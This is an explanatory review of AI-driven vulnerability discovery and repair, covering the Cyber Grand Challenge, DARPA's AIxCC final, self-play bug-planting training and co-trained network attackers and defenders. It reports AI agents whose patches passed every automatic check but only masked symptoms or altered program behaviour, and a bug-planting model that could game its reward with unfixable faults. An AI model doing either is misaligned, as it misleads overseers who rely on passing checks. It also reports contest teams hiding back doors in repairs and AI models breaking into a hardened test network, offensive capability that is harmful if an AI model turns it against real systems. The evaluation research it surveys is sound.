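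Patching on that schedule was hard because a system had to recognise that someone had exploited it. The organisers told each team when its programs crashed, but a crash didn't always mean a successful attack. The comparison is also made with hindsight. Team Shellphish point out that every team could find decisions it would change, and that Mayhem might have dominated if it hadn't broken down.

Patching also had little value because the attackers were weak. If rivals had exploited every program in every round, an idle system would have earned only 142,200 points, while one that patched each program once, with no loss of availability, could have earned up to 268,000. Even the best system, Mayhem, was far from that strong. It went on to play against 14 human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference held the same week, and finished last, though only 2% behind the team above it. The low value of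 patching fits the earlier model of a program with 100 flaws, in which repairs matter little when both sides find few of the flaws.

### When an attack gives the exploit away

The scoring formula doesn't deduct points for attacking, but an attack can still backfire because the victim can record the exploit and use it against others, including the attacker. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, call this a ricochet. Patching can also help rivals, who can compare the patched program with the original, find the flaw, and build an exploit that works on every machine that hasn't installed the patch yet.

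Bao and colleagues built a two-player model that includes both kinds of leak. Neither player knows whether the other has found the flaw. In each round, a player that knows of it can attack, release a patch or keep the flaw secret for later. Once a patch is out, both players start installing it, which takes time. Five quantities describe each player: its chance of finding the flaw, its chance of capturing an exploit used against it, how fast it installs patches, how many rounds it needs to turn a patch into an exploit, and how much it gains from attacking.

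The game is zero-sum, and the researchers solve it by working backwards from the last round. At each step they calculate the best action for each player, given how likely the other is to know of the flaw and what will happen in later rounds. Earlier models had allowed only one choice, to attack or to disclose, and one of them led to the conclusion that at least one player should always attack.

That conclusion fails in one of Bao and colleagues' examples. Player 1 gains 2 points for each round in which it attacks, and player 2 gains 20, because player 1 has more to lose. Player 2 has only a 1% chance per round of finding the flaw by itself, but a 90% chance of capturing an exploit used against it. If player 1 attacks, it gains 2 points, but player 2's chance of having the exploit in the next round rises from 1% to about 90%, which adds about 18 points to player 1's expected loss in that round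 alone.

Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, because player 2 might eventually find it. Player 1 therefore does best to release a patch. Player 2 would need 20 rounds to turn the patch into an exploit, and by then player 1 would have installed the patch everywhere. Player 2 would also choose to patch if it found the flaw first, so neither player attacks.

This peace depends on both players' defences. When Bao and colleagues set the chance of capturing an exploit to zero, both players attacked as soon as they found the flaw and continued until the end. When the researchers slowed player 2's patching, player 1 attacked, because player 2 still had vulnerable machines after player 1 had finished patching its own.

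A player can use a patch to prepare an attack. In one example, player 1 can patch 90% of its machines in a round and player 2 only 10%. Player 1's best strategy is to release the patch and attack two rounds later, when few of its own machines are still vulnerable but most of player 2's are. A player that patches faster may therefore have more reason to attack.

### Testing the model on the contest

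The researchers, who included Brumley and members of Shellphish, tested the model by replaying the contest with a more strategic Mechanical Phish. They treated its six rivals as a single opponent. The contest wasn't zero-sum, so they calculated the best action for the current round instead of planning through to the end.

In the first test, the researchers estimated each side's skills from the first 80 rounds and applied the model to the remaining rounds, which involved 11 programs. Mechanical Phish's score rose from 38,598.7 to 40,733.3, higher than any rival's on those programs. It did better on five programs and no worse on the other six. Part of the gain came from withdrawing patches after the first round of feedback showed how much they reduced availability.

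The second test estimated the skills from only the first 15 rounds and then covered the whole contest. Mechanical Phish's score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have lifted it from third place to second, 1,499 points behind Mayhem, and earned the team another $250,000. The strategic version had the same tools for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws as the original, so the 5.5% gain came purely from changing when it used them.

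The replay kept the rivals' actions fixed, although real rivals might have changed theirs in response. The model also assumes that each player knows the other's skills, but a player could hide them, for instance by never attacking. Bao and colleagues left it to later work to test how much errors in estimating those skills would matter.

Teams in the real contest tried to deceive each other. Price and colleagues describe one team that planted a fake flaw in most of its repaired programs. The flaw was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Other teams hid back doors in their repairs so that they could break into any rival that copied those repairs, but no rival copied them. The organisers also found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team's repair had introduced by accident.

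## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), the systems searched copies of real open-source programs for flaws and repaired what they found, with no opponents to attack. An idle system would have scored nothing, whereas in the 2016 contest it would have come third. The systems again didn't train against each other, so AIxCC doesn't test co-training, but it does show how well one system performs both tasks on the same programs and how much repair depends on attack.

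DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final, which opened in late June 2025. Over about 143 hours, their systems analysed 53 software projects written in C and Java without human help, and 48 counted towards the score. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the language models couldn't have seen them in training.

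Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the teams' code, the organisers' database and discussions with all seven teams. Many of the researchers belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta, and others to rival teams or the organisers. They sent draft sections to every finalist for review.

### More points for repair

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a patch earned three times as many points as a proof of vulnerability submitted at the same time:

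| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Verdict on whether an automated bug report is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle, which links findings about the same flaw | −4 to 7 |

The points for a patch, proof or verdict fell steadily as the deadline approached. A system that immediately submitted a proof and a patch for the same flaw, and bundled them correctly, earned 12 points: 2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle. A proof only had to crash the program, not take control of it, so the contest tested only the first part of a real attack.

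In *AIxCC* (2025), a DARPA podcast episode, programme manager Andrew Carney says the challenge emphasised repair because many people were already working on finding flaws automatically, but there was a gap in producing patches.

The organisers also multiplied each system's points on a project by an accuracy factor. If a share $r$ of its counted submissions was correct, the factor was

$$1 - (1-r)^4$$

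This penalty was mild at first. Suppose a system has earned 12 points from a correct proof, patch and bundle. If it then submits one wrong patch, $r$ falls to 0.75 and it loses 0.05 points. With three wrong patches it loses 0.75 points in total, and with nine it loses 3.8. A correct patch for another flaw would earn about 3 points or more, so a first guess was worth submitting even if it had only a 2% chance of being right.

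Some rivalry remained, because a patch scored only if it stopped every known proof of the flaw, including those from other teams and the organisers. According to *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) by Trail of Bits, which finished second, this encouraged patches that fix the cause of a flaw instead of filtering out one crashing input. It also gave teams a reason to break each other's patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* reports that the team's system tested proofs against existing patches and deliberately submitted ones that might defeat a rival's. A late second proof could lower the team's own score by at most a point, because the organisers scored only the latest proof of each flaw.

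### One flaw, from fuzzing to patch

One of the smallest projects was shadowsocks-libev, a proxy program with about 19,000 lines of C. The organisers planted five flaws in the function that reads JSON, a common text format for data. In each, the program could access memory beyond the block it had set aside. A typical system would handle one of these flaws as follows:

1. A fuzzer tests the function through a small program that the organisers supply. It keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them further.
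2. A memory checker stops the program when it goes outside the block and reports the line of code responsible.
3. The system runs the input again to confirm the crash, checks that it hasn't already reported the same flaw, and submits the input as a proof.
4. A language model reads the crash report and the surrounding code, then writes a patch. Here the patch should check the size of the data before using the memory.
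5. The system rebuilds the program, confirms that the proof no longer crashes it and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model tries again.
6. The system submits the patch. After the deadline, the organisers test it against every proof of that flaw.

Fuzzing could find most of the flaws in this project, and the repair follows a standard pattern, but systems still made mistakes. The five flaws differed only in their line numbers, so some systems treated them as one flaw and discarded valid proofs. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues found a patch for one of the flaws that passed every automatic check but contained an extra instruction that stopped part of the function from ever running.

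### What the systems found and fixed

The published success rates differ because DARPA changed its count of the planted flaws. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported the original rates, 77% found and 61% patched, which assume 70 planted flaws. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the total to 63, but the numbers found and patched didn't change. The table also includes the semifinal, using the counts Carney presented at the award ceremony (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*).

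| Flaws | Total planted | Found | Patched | Patched, as a share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 68% |
| Final, original count | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) | 80% |
| Final, corrected count | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 80% |
| Previously unknown flaws in the final, DARPA's count | | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Previously unknown flaws in the final, later study | | 25 | 12 | 48% |

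The teams patched 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the flaws they identified. DARPA's corrected announcement mistakenly gives the second figure as 68%.

The last two rows cover real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why they count seven more than DARPA did, but DARPA published its figures while the organisers were still reporting the flaws to the projects' maintainers. On either count, the systems repaired a smaller share of the real flaws than of the planted ones. In DARPA's count, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C.

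The 80% rate also overstates how well individual systems did, because it counts a flaw as patched if any of the seven systems patched it, even if the system that found it could not. The next table shows each team separately. Its numbers of correct submissions are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' accuracy rates. The table covers planted and real flaws and excludes duplicates.

| Team | Correct proofs / submitted | Correct patches / submitted | Final score |
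|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 / 43 | 31 / 37 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 / 31 | 19 / 24 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 / 55 | 20 / 63 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 / 35 | 14 / 60 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 / 31 | 11 / 11 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 / 45 | 3 / 4 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 9.6 |

Together, the teams submitted 203 correct proofs but only 99 correct patches, a ratio of 49%. One patch can fix several flaws, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. 42-b3yond-6ug also lost most of its patches to a software bug. Without that team, the ratio rises to 59%, still well below 80%.

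### Cost, time and progress since the semifinal

The seven systems spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA advertised a cost of about $152 per task, and Carney's slides define a task as any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle. At that rate, the total implies about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' figures contain only about 430 after duplicates are removed. Repeated proofs probably explain much of the difference, since Lacrosse's system sent over 1,200 for one flaw. The total comes to about $3,600 for each of the 99 correct patches, including the cost of finding the flaws and of failed attempts.

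The average time to write a patch for a flaw fell from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final, not counting the time to install it. At the award ceremony, a US health official said that patching a flaw in health care takes an average of 491 days, according to CyberScoop.

Between the semifinal and the final, the share of planted flaws that systems found rose by 48 percentage points (2.3 in log-odds), and the share they patched rose by 43 points (1.8). Finding therefore improved more than patching on both scales, even though a rule change should have helped patching more. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could score, whereas in the final it could also score by patching a flaw that only others had proved.

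The cause of the overall rise is harder to identify. The finalists were the best of the original field, and they had another year to work on their systems. They also had access to newer language models and could practise in three unscored rounds. The programs and flaws were different too.

### Patches that pass every test but are wrong

A proof of vulnerability is much easier to check than a patch. The proof works if it crashes the program every time. A patch has to stop every input that could trigger the flaw without changing the program's normal behaviour, and no set of tests covers all of that.

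Zhang and colleagues measured the problem by giving two simple AI agents a working proof, a crash report and the code for each of the 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running a model that the finalists could have used. The other, MultiRetrieval, was a minimal program that searched code and wrote patches, taken from Team Atlanta's system. Security experts then reviewed the patches that had passed all the automatic checks:

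| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed | Correct on review | Wrong, as a share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 46% |

The agents repaired about half of the flaws, although they appeared to have repaired 84% and 90% based on the automatic checks alone. Claude Code's patches cost only $120 in language-model time to produce, but checking them took a week of expert work.

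Some patches hid the symptom without correcting the mistake that caused it. For example, when a program could get stuck in an endless loop, an agent might just limit the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours along the edges of pictures, an error the library's tests didn't cover.

The more accurate finalists did better than the simple agents. Of the patches that counted towards their accuracy, 16% of Team Atlanta's and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the finalists filtered their patches before submitting them, while the experts reviewed the simple agents' patches across all 63 flaws. But the filtering itself seems to have helped. The accurate systems generally tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the repaired program or asked a language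 model to look for mistakes. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct, though this may also be because it submitted only its safest ones.

Repair was hardest when the crash report didn't show where the mistake was. Seven of the Java flaws received no correct patch from any finalist or from either of the two simple agents, and four of those seven were endless loops. A timeout from an endless loop reveals much less about the mistake's location than a crash at a particular line. The organisers' page *Arch Assembly Full*, on a challenge built from the document library Apache POI, lists five teams with scoring proofs and none with a scoring patch.

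*Prism*, a later repair system, showed the same weakness on a larger set of 92 AIxCC flaws. *Prism* (2026) reports that the system fixed 77 of them. It fixed 13 of the 21 flaws (62%) whose crash reports didn't mention the code that needed changing, compared with 90% of the others.

### How finding flaws helped repair them

A repair system can use a proof to test its patches. In its account of the final, Team Atlanta calls proofs the "oracle" for its patches, meaning the check on whether a patch has probably worked. The team's system ran several repair agents on the same flaw, which is useful only if the system can distinguish good patches from bad ones. Before the final, Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Shellphish all decided not to submit any patch without a proof.

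Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes a practice round in which the company's system found a memory flaw in the database program SQLite and patched it before it had a proof. The proof it later produced showed that the patch was incomplete, so the system wrote another. Its early patch for a second flaw in the same part of SQLite worked. Without proofs, the system would have had no direct way to tell that only one of the two early patches worked.

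Within each system, better attack skill directly improved defence. Better defence helped attack much less, because finding a flaw didn't require the ability to repair it. The system 42-b3yond-6ug proved that 41 flaws existed but submitted almost no working patches.

However, the rules exaggerated this dependence. The organisers could check a patch only against known proofs, so a correct patch for a real flaw that nobody had proved counted as a mistake. This didn't happen with planted flaws, because the organisers had their own proofs of them.

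Three finalists tried patching without proofs: Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse. They submitted these patches late and limited their number to reduce the risk. Theori's system produced three correct ones, according to Team Atlanta. Carney's slides also list three of the 11 patches for real flaws as made without a proof, possibly the same three.

The shadowsocks flaws were another exception. Three systems repaired some of them without proofs for those particular flaws, including two that normally needed a proof to write a patch. The same mistake appeared in several places, so a patch for one could fix the others. A system may still have found the whole group through one proof, so these repairs don't show that it can do without proofs altogether.

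### Scoring, better models and reliability

The scoring had a large effect on the rankings. 42-b3yond-6ug proved more flaws than any team except Team Atlanta and would have come second on discovery points alone, but it finished sixth. Across all seven teams, patches earned about 516 points and proofs 358, even though there were half as many correct patches as proofs.

The accuracy factor also kept Theori out of second place. Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 of them and finished 8.7 points behind. Patching without proofs was only one cause, since 21 of its 55 counted proofs were also wrong. Most of its wrong submissions came in bursts on a few projects. Its three correct patches without proofs would have earned 9 to 18 points before the penalty, so patching without proofs may have gained Theori about as many points as it lost.

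Better scoring incentives can't make a language model understand a program. After the contest, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) provided evidence on that ability by retesting the 63 planted flaws with ten combinations of models and agent software from early 2026. As in the earlier experiment, each agent received a working proof of the flaw, so the test measured only repair.

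The best combinations of model and agent software correctly repaired about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code with the older model. The share of passing patches that were wrong fell from 38% to about 20%. Changing the model generally made more difference than changing the agent software. The true improvement may be larger, because the older result pooled three runs, while each newer combination ran only once.

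Even so, the experts found 145 wrong patches across the ten combinations. The most common fault was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Team Atlanta then had another agent choose among patches from several combinations, without telling it which were correct. The agent's choices usually beat the best single combination on the harder flaws, and three candidates were generally enough. Comparing patches can therefore catch some mistakes that the automatic tests miss.

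Language models also helped the finalists find flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers under good conditions and found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often must follow complicated formats. Six of the seven finalists found between 7 and 16 flaws that these fuzzers had missed. The researchers attribute most of this advantage to language models, especially when the system had information about which part of the code had recently changed.

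But most of the difference in scores came from whether the systems kept running. Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the final. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, then stopped gaining ground after the third and fourth phases. The most likely cause was a project based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which needed about a terabyte of disk space once built. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory, and its system never recovered.

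Team Atlanta, the winner, also nearly failed. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that its system would skip repairs in any file whose path contained the word "fuzz". The rule was meant to stop the system from changing the test programs, but the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in project names during practice, so the rule could have blocked every patch.

Because of these failures, a low score doesn't show that a system was bad at finding or repairing flaws. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only ordinary fuzzing and a simple repair agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

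## Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws with the same AI

The AIxCC systems already had their skills when the contest began, so it couldn't show whether practice at breaking software makes a model better at repairing it. Several research groups have tested this by training one model in both roles. In these experiments, the model attacks by planting new bugs in working programs, whereas a real attacker has to find existing flaws.

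### Planting bugs and repairing them

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model from Meta with 32 billion weights on 512 GPUs. The planter and the repairer share those weights. Each round works as follows:

1. The planter receives a real program and works out how to run its tests. It then breaks the program by deleting code or undoing an earlier change.
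2. It removes or weakens the tests that would expose the bug, because real bugs often get past a project's existing tests.
3. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the change and fail after it, and that every altered file contributes to the failure.
4. The repairer receives the broken program and the missing tests, and typically makes eight attempts.
5. The results update the shared weights. Some failed repairs go back to the repairer as new bugs.

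The repairer earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 if they don't, so if a share $s$ of its attempts succeed, it averages $2s-1$. The planter loses 1 for an invalid bug, and for a valid one it earns

$$\begin{cases} 1-1.8s & \text{if some attempts succeed and some fail}\\ -0.8 & \text{if all succeed or all fail}\end{cases}$$

When at least one attempt succeeds, the two rewards add up to $0.2s$, so the game is nearly zero-sum. But if no attempt fixes the bug, both sides are penalized, the planter by 0.8 and the repairer by 1. Without its penalty, the planter could win every round by planting bugs that are impossible to fix.

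The planter also can't aim for a success rate just above zero, because all eight attempts at such a bug would usually fail. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the planter's average reward is

$$1-1.8\,\big[\,p+(1-p)^8\,\big]$$

which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. The planter therefore does best with bugs that the repairer fixes about a quarter of the time.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. Throughout training, the self-play model also scored higher than a version trained on problem descriptions and tests prepared by people. Both benchmarks describe their problems in ordinary English. The self-play repairer had never been trained on such descriptions, so what it learned carried over to a somewhat different task.

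Wei and colleagues then removed parts of the method to test which ones mattered. A model trained only to plant bugs got worse at repairing them. A model trained only to repair, using bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, improved less than one that kept producing new bugs. But when Wei and colleagues rewarded the planter for any valid bug, regardless of how often the repairer fixed it, the results were almost as good as with the full method. The benefit seems to come mainly from a fresh supply of bugs, and very little from rewarding the planter for bugs that are hard to repair. They suspect that the repairer's success rate over eight attempts is too noisy for the planter to learn much from.

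The planter wasn't tested separately, so the experiment can't show which role gained more. Even if it became much better at planting flaws, it wouldn't necessarily be a better attacker, since it never has to find or exploit them.

### When the bugs stop being useful

Wei and colleagues argue that a developer should not want both sides to play as well as possible in their game, although that is generally the goal in chess or Go. A sufficiently capable planter could add a fault that makes the program fail at random, then scramble the code so thoroughly that the repairer can't find it. By choosing how often the program fails, the planter could hold the repairer's success at its own preferred rate forever, and the repairer would learn nothing. A less capable planter could do something similar by making one narrow kind of task harder and harder. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the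 bugs on varied real code and stopping the planter from drifting far from its original instructions.

Self-play can stall long before the planter becomes that capable. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented the method with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and a starting set of only 101 software problems. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated tests.

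Results on 63 planted bugs suggest why. The repairer made four attempts at each bug. All four failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three. The training method learns by comparing attempts at the same bug, so the repairer learned only from the 13 bugs with mixed results. Even a repairer that fixes a certain kind of bug 5% of the time will fail all four attempts at such a bug 81% of the time.

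Liang and colleagues got further by adding a stronger model as a teacher, which did not itself learn. The teacher fixed 17 of the 47 hopeless bugs at least once. The repairer first imitated some of the teacher's repairs, then practised on bugs that it could now fix some of the time, which raised its score to 31.7%. With the same teacher but without the new way of choosing bugs, it scored 29.9%. In this case, the defender needed outside help to keep learning from its opponent.

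Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, measured both roles using a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and found that both improved within the game. Later versions of the planter produced harder bugs for a frozen repairer, and later versions of the repairer fixed more of the bugs produced by a frozen planter.

However, the repairer at first improved on bugs from outside the game, then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. The planter had drifted towards strange bugs that programmers would be unlikely to write. Tests can confirm that a program is broken, but not whether the mistake is realistic.

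To correct this, Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs from people and language models. They rewarded the planter for making similar changes and mixed the reference bugs into the repairer's practice. The table shows how many bugs from each source the repairer fixed on its first attempt:

| Source of the bug | Ordinary self-play | Self-play with reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7% | 65.0% |
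| A language model, then edited by people | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| A small Qwen model | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The untrained model averaged 25.8%, so the reference bugs more than tripled the gain from self-play. Most of the extra improvement was on bugs written by language models. There were 127 bugs from each source, so the difference on bugs written by people was fewer than two programs.

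Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of a learning opponent. When the planter was frozen and the repairer also practised on reference bugs, the repairer averaged 27.9%. When the planter learned too, the repairer's average rose to 29.5%, a gain of about eight bugs out of 508. This was much smaller than the gain from making the planter's bugs realistic.

### Attackers and defenders on simulated networks

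In network simulators, the attacker starts with access to one computer and tries to take over others, while the defender watches for signs of an intruder and can block traffic or restore infected machines. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends training the two sides together where feasible. Few studies have done so, and even fewer have tested the resulting defender against an attacker it hadn't trained with.

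Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, ran such a test on a simulated network of ten machines. Their held-out attacker had trained alone, on a network with no defender. The table gives its average score over 25 games, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Defender | Held-out attacker's score |
|---|---|
| None | 320.6 ± 34.1 |
| Trained against random attacks | 127.1 ± 52.1 |
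| Co-trained with a learning attacker | 98.5 ± 22.6 |

The co-trained defender cut the attacker's score by 69%. It also did better than the defender trained against random attacks, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that the attacker needs to keep learning, because training against a competent but frozen attacker might have worked just as well.

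The attacker didn't visibly benefit from co-training. Against the co-trained defender, it scored 96.4, compared with 137.8 for a similar attacker that had trained alone. On an undefended network, Kunz and colleagues report 309.7 for the co-trained attacker in one experiment and 117.9 in another. They don't explain the discrepancy, but both figures are below the 320.2 scored by the attacker that trained alone.

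If co-training favoured either side here, it favoured the defender. But the simulation made the defender's task much easier, because the defender could see exactly which machines the attacker had infected and the attacker had few routes through the network. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network or a less well-informed defender might change the result.

Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a seemingly gloomier result in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*. Attackers and defenders both scored lower when they evolved together than when each evolved against a fixed opponent. The experiments used CAGE 4, a contest built on the CybORG simulator, in which five defenders protect an office and military network. In each generation, the researchers kept the best attackers and defenders, altered them and tested them again.

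This doesn't mean that co-training made either side weaker, because high scores are easier to get against a fixed opponent, which never adapts. The fixed attacker was so easy to beat that the random starting population already included a defender with a perfect score. Those games lasted only 75 steps, compared with 500 in the standard contest, which may have given the attacker too little time to do damage. Once the attacker started learning, the defender's score could only stay the same or fall, even if its skill was rising. Testing both kinds of defender against the same new attackers would show which was stronger, but Hemberg and colleagues left such tests to future work.

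### Defenders that know only one attacker

Evidence from training only the attacker supports the case for co-training. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights to plan attacks on four existing CAGE 4 defenders that could not learn in response. The defenders' scores worsened by 628% on average, meaning their losses grew about sevenfold.

But an attacker can cause that kind of collapse without learning. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, adjusted the contest's standard attacker by hand so that it gained control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. Losses rose from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL Expert, the two most widely used defenders. A defender trained against one scripted attacker may be unprepared for a different script.

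Defenders in an earlier CAGE contest had a similar weakness. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes one that had a separate strategy for each of two known attackers and tried to recognise which it was facing. When one attacker moved more slowly than usual, the defender mistook it for the other and did very badly. The paper also reports that a defender trained against both attackers did slightly better against one of them than a defender trained only against that attacker. Training against varied attackers can therefore help even against a familiar one, and a learning attacker is one way to provide that variety.

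Another way is to train the attacker and defender separately and then add each to the other's training. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports the first step. Its trained attackers and defenders each outperformed hand-written versions, but the defenders' costs rose significantly when they faced the trained attackers. The paper suggests adding the trained attacker to the defender's future opponents, which would turn separate training into a slow form of co-training.

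Anyone who tries this in CAGE 4 will need to repeat the training several times. Rice and colleagues found that two identical copies of KEEP could score up to 14.9 points apart on the same 100 games, because the defender chooses some of its actions at random. When they retrained KEEP three times with its original settings and some repairs to the training program, the average scores ranged from −190 to −317, so a gain of 50 points after a single co-training run could be luck.

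### What counts as a successful defence

A defender can stop an intruder by switching everything off, so simulations usually penalise the defender for disrupting the network. The size and form of that penalty can determine which side appears to be ahead.

In Kunz and colleagues' simulation, the defender had to keep at least 60% of the network available. A defender that acted at random broke this rule after an average of 140 steps and lost 5,000 points. Its opponent, which also acted at random, had scored only 61. The defence had gone fairly well if measured only by what the intruder achieved, but it had failed badly at keeping the network usable.

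The rule also affected what each side learned. At first, a game ended as soon as the defender broke the rule. The defender did this so often early in training that the attacker kept having to start again and never learned to get far into the network. By the end of training, the attacker scored only 6, even with no defender present. Kunz and colleagues then kept the penalty but let the game continue, and the attacker's score on the undefended network rose to 309.7. The defender had looked strong in the earlier result because the training had left the attacker weak.

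In CAGE 4, a defender loses one point each time it orders the simulator to restore a machine, even if the machine is busy and the simulator discards the order. The contest's published reward tables don't list this penalty, but Rice and colleagues found that it accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and for 40 of the 51 points by which KEEP trails H-MARL Expert. Most of the gap between the two defenders therefore comes from how often they order restores rather than from the harm the attacker does.

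Penalizing a defender for restoring computers has some justification, since restoring a real computer interrupts someone's work. But a researcher who sees only the total score can't tell whether co-training taught the defender to stop more attacks or to restore fewer computers.

The definition of a successful defence matters just as much when language models attack and defend real programs. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025) put AI agents into 23 contests in which each team tries to break into its rival's machine while protecting its own. The agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases and patched a flaw in 54.3%, a statistically significant difference. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep their services running, and to 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion as well. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly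 from the attackers' rate, so these contests support a defensive advantage only if a patch counts even when it takes the service down.

*BountyBench* (2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by requiring a repaired program to keep working. It contains 40 flaws that organisations had paid people for reporting. In one task, an agent has to find a flaw without being told about it. In the other two, it receives a description of the flaw and has to exploit or repair it. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running the model o3, found 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 47.5% and repaired 90%. Anthropic's Claude Code exploited 57.5% and repaired 87.5%.

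These agents look much better at defence, but they were coding tools, built for work similar to repairing programs. More general agents scored between 17.5% and 67.5% on exploitation and between 25% and 60% on repair, and were not consistently better at defence. Changing the software around a model can therefore change whether it seems better at attack or defence.

The repair scores may also be too high. If 38 to 46% of the Codex repairs counted as successful were wrong, the same share as among the AIxCC patches that experts reviewed, its repair score would fall from 90% to between 49 and 56%, much closer to its exploitation score.

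The low score for finding flaws matters to both attackers and defenders, because neither can act on a flaw it doesn't know about. As models find more flaws, their skill at exploiting and repairing them will matter more, and the balance will depend on which side acts first. These agents all date from 2025, so current models would probably score higher. The tests measure what a model is good at, but they can't show whether co-training would widen or narrow the gap, because none of them trained attackers and defenders against each other.

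### Repair outside the laboratory

For many open-source projects, finding flaws is already faster than fixing them. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests their code continuously and has found large numbers of flaws. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *PATCHISLAND* that people still do most of the work that follows, such as grouping crashes by cause and writing patches, and they describe this as a major bottleneck.

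Their system, which handled repairs for AIxCC's winning team, tries to automate that work. A fuzzer may produce hundreds of crashes from a single mistake, so the system tries each new crash on the patched versions of the program it has already made. If an existing patch stops the crash, the system assumes it has already dealt with the flaw. Otherwise, several AI agents try to repair it, starting with those that have most often produced correct patches. The order matters because the system accepts the first patch that passes its checks, and some agents work quickly but tend to remove the faulty function instead of fixing it.

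In the team's own tests, the system repaired 84 of 92 flaws. In the AIxCC final, it patched a previously unknown flaw in PDFBox, a library for handling PDF files, and the project's maintainers adopted an identical patch. That is better evidence of a good repair than a passing test, though it concerns only one flaw.

Writing patches faster doesn't shorten the time people take to check, release and install them. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox suggest that a well-staffed project can keep up with a sudden rise in discovered flaws. A library with one or two volunteer maintainers may not be able to, even with the same model.

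Field results like Mozilla's are also weak evidence about co-training, because they depend on the model's ability, the skill of the engineers who used it and the state of the code beforehand. A project could fix many more flaws than it did a year earlier without any change in how AI developers train attackers and defenders.

Meanwhile, attack skill has continued to rise quickly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and hadn't deliberately left a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

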